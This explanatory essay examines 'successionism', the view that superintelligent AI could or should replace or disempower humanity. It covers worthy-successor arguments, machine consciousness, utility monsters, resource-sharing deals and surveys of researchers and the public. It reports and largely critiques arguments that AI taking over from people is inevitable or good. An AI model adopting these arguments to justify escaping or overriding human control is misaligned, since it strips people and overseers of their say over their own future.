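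Even people who dislike handing over control may see no better option. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative he has heard, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, the practical question is whether to build it, because people may have no way of keeping control once it exists.

### Worthy successors

Successionists care less about what happens to people. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis by the political theorist Charles Rubin, quotes Moravec's forecast of a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec thought of this as children taking over from their parents, who generally hope their children will surpass them and don't expect to stay in charge forever.

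Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a way of training AI by rewarding success), makes a more fatalistic case. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession to AI is "inevitable" and that people should not resist it, even though the machines may displace them from existence. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he argued that no single authority can speak for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around tend to gain resources and power. These steps might show that succession will happen, but they don't show that it would be good or that people should not resist it, just as most people try to postpone death even though it is inevitable.

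Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the success of replacing humanity depends on what the successor is like. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article, he held an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Some of those involved think it would be wrong to block AI that could be morally superior to humans. If an earlier species had prevented humans from evolving, it would also have prevented all human music and friendship, and people who now block a greater form of mind might be making the same mistake.

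Rubin replies that successionists describe the machine world in terms that appeal to humans, although its inhabitants would not be human. A lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified in a modern city. People know even less about the lives of machines that redesign themselves. Such machines would have no particular reason to keep the qualities that people had admired in them. Moravec himself expected that people who copied their minds into machines would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to compete, until their old memories and interests were gone.

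Duvenaud expects competition to decide which qualities last. Sight, memory and language are useful to almost any mind, so nobody has to protect them. Children's laughter, family farms and most other things that people love for no practical reason probably won't help anyone compete. The result could be a civilisation that, like a swarm of locusts, grows for the sake of growing. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if a process that had killed or disempowered people produced a future those people would have admired.

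### An empty Disneyland

How bad this outcome would be depends greatly on whether the AI systems would be conscious. In 2014, Bostrom warned about an economy without consciousness, a society of technological wonders "with nobody there to benefit", and compared it to a Disneyland without children.

The society in which everyone lives for 200 years could take two forms. In both, people's lives are the same and people account for one-millionth of the minds. In the first, the other minds enjoy their existence. People are a tiny minority in a flourishing world, and it would be strange to call that world a catastrophe because they don't run it. In the second, the machines feel nothing. People and animals are the only beings for whom anything can go well or badly, so nearly everything of value in the civilisation depends on them, even though they are vestigial in the economy and receive almost none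 of the resources.

Nobody knows how to tell these versions apart from the outside, since a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it.

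If AI systems can suffer, human control could itself be a moral disaster. Wiblin put this to Duvenaud as the best case for human disempowerment, since people might use conscious machines for their own purposes forever and never ask what the machines wanted. Duvenaud answered that AI systems in charge might do the same to weaker AI systems, because oppression has arisen so often in human history. This is a good reason to doubt that AI rule would solve the problem, but it doesn't excuse people who ignore the problem. They could give conscious machines legal protection without letting them govern.

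### Ten people on an acre

Duvenaud worries that the wellbeing of digital minds could become an argument for getting rid of people. He imagines his family living in great comfort on an acre of land, having accepted an economy they no longer understand. To everyone else, this starts to look like criminal decadence, because the land and energy used by ten or a hundred people could run millions of virtual beings, who may be kinder, more interesting and more deserving. Keeping "legacy humans" comes to seem selfish, and objecting to their replacement might even count as prejudice in favour of one's own species.

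He compares this to property taxes, which many people defend because they push older couples out of large houses and make room for young families. But those couples can sell and buy a smaller house, while a legacy human who lost her acre might have nowhere else to live.

Shulman and Bostrom provide the philosophical basis for such an argument with their idea of "super-beneficiaries", beings that gain far more wellbeing than people do from the same resources. Digital minds could qualify by needing fewer resources and running faster than people, and designers might also give them more intense pleasures that never grew dull. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick invented a similar creature, the "utility monster", to argue against utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total wellbeing. If the monster always gains more from each meal than anyone else would, utilitarians apparently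 have to give it all the food.

Uncertainty about machine consciousness is a weaker reason to keep a major place for humans than it seems. Suppose an acre could support either ten people or a million digital minds, each of which would have as good a life as a person if it were conscious. Someone who maximised expected wellbeing would choose the machines if the chance that they were conscious exceeded one in 100,000, and few philosophers could honestly claim to be that certain that they weren't. Uncertainty is a much better reason to wait. If civilisation could last a billion years, a century spent finding out would take up a ten-millionth of that time, whereas nobody could undo human extinction if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

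The existing inhabitants also have rights. Most people think it wrong to kill one healthy person to save five others with her organs, and it seems even worse to kill her so that five new people can exist, since people who never exist have no grounds for complaint. These rights strongly protect the family on the acre at first, but less so once the digital minds exist and need somewhere to run. They also don't settle how much of the Earth the family's descendants could claim.

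People may also be entitled to favour their own kind. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* imagines an engineered forest with glowing mushrooms, trees that grow handholds for climbers, and bears that never attack anyone. Its author would love to visit but would not want it to replace the forests that exist. Dean Ball calls his version of this attitude "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that humans are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it. The article agrees with his conclusion but criticises him for never saying which human virtues or values make that control worth defending.

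Critics can fairly object to favouring humans out of loyalty to our own kind, because people have also used such loyalty to defend racism. Partiality is easier to justify when it stops short of harming others. Parents may feed their own children first, for example, but not by stealing another child's dinner. Similarly, humans could reasonably insist on keeping a home for themselves, but would find it much harder to justify denying conscious machines any resources at all.

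Shulman and Bostrom suggest a division that could satisfy nearly everyone. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and people received the other 0.01 per cent, a utilitarian who would have given digital minds everything would get 99.99 per cent of what she wanted. If the economy also became a million times larger, people's share would be a hundred times today's entire output, and most people would be about as happy with that as with the whole economy. It therefore seems unnecessary to fight over whose welfare counts for more.

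Such an agreement would be hard to reach and keep. Wiblin expects one, because AI systems and people would have to divide up the solar system anyway and the Earth is a tiny part of it. Duvenaud asks who would sign it. A monkey in a forest beside a growing city may be safe if a single government decides to protect the forest, but if the city grows plot by plot, somebody will always want the next piece of land. He thinks good outcomes probably require strong global coordination, and he fears that people will lose their influence before AI makes it possible. Such coordination could also make a bad arrangement permanent.

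### What developers and the public say

Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay in November 2026. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent disempowerment under a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other direction for humanity once superintelligence existed. He feared extinction more. She found that many people there considered such a handover one of the better outcomes, and she overheard some say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She writes that outright successionism doesn't seem common, and that building a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. Her essay is based on her own conversations, so it can't show how widespread these opinions are.

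Ball gives a similar account from inside the industry in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that expresses his personal views. He says many people in technology expect human primacy to end, though they usually say so quietly or not at all. Some of them hope machines that valued people would share the wealth.

Axios reported in the same month that some Anthropic employees thought people should hand over authority safely instead of struggling to keep it. Yeni Şafak reported in *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* that Anthropic disputed this, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had spoken up for human control. The claims about Anthropic came from unnamed sources, and Mowshowitz suspects that the criticism largely reflected a message that OpenAI, a competitor, had been promoting.

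Public opinion depends heavily on the question. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 per cent of Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Support was 75 per cent in China, while 60 per cent of Americans and 69 per cent of Britons were opposed. Support for the idea may only reflect people's opinion of politicians. When the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed Americans in 2023, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69 per cent a ban on sentient AI, but 38 per cent thought sentient AI should have legal rights if it existed.

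In 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question presented the two outcomes as comparable, so the answers don't show how many researchers would object to losing control if everyone lived well.
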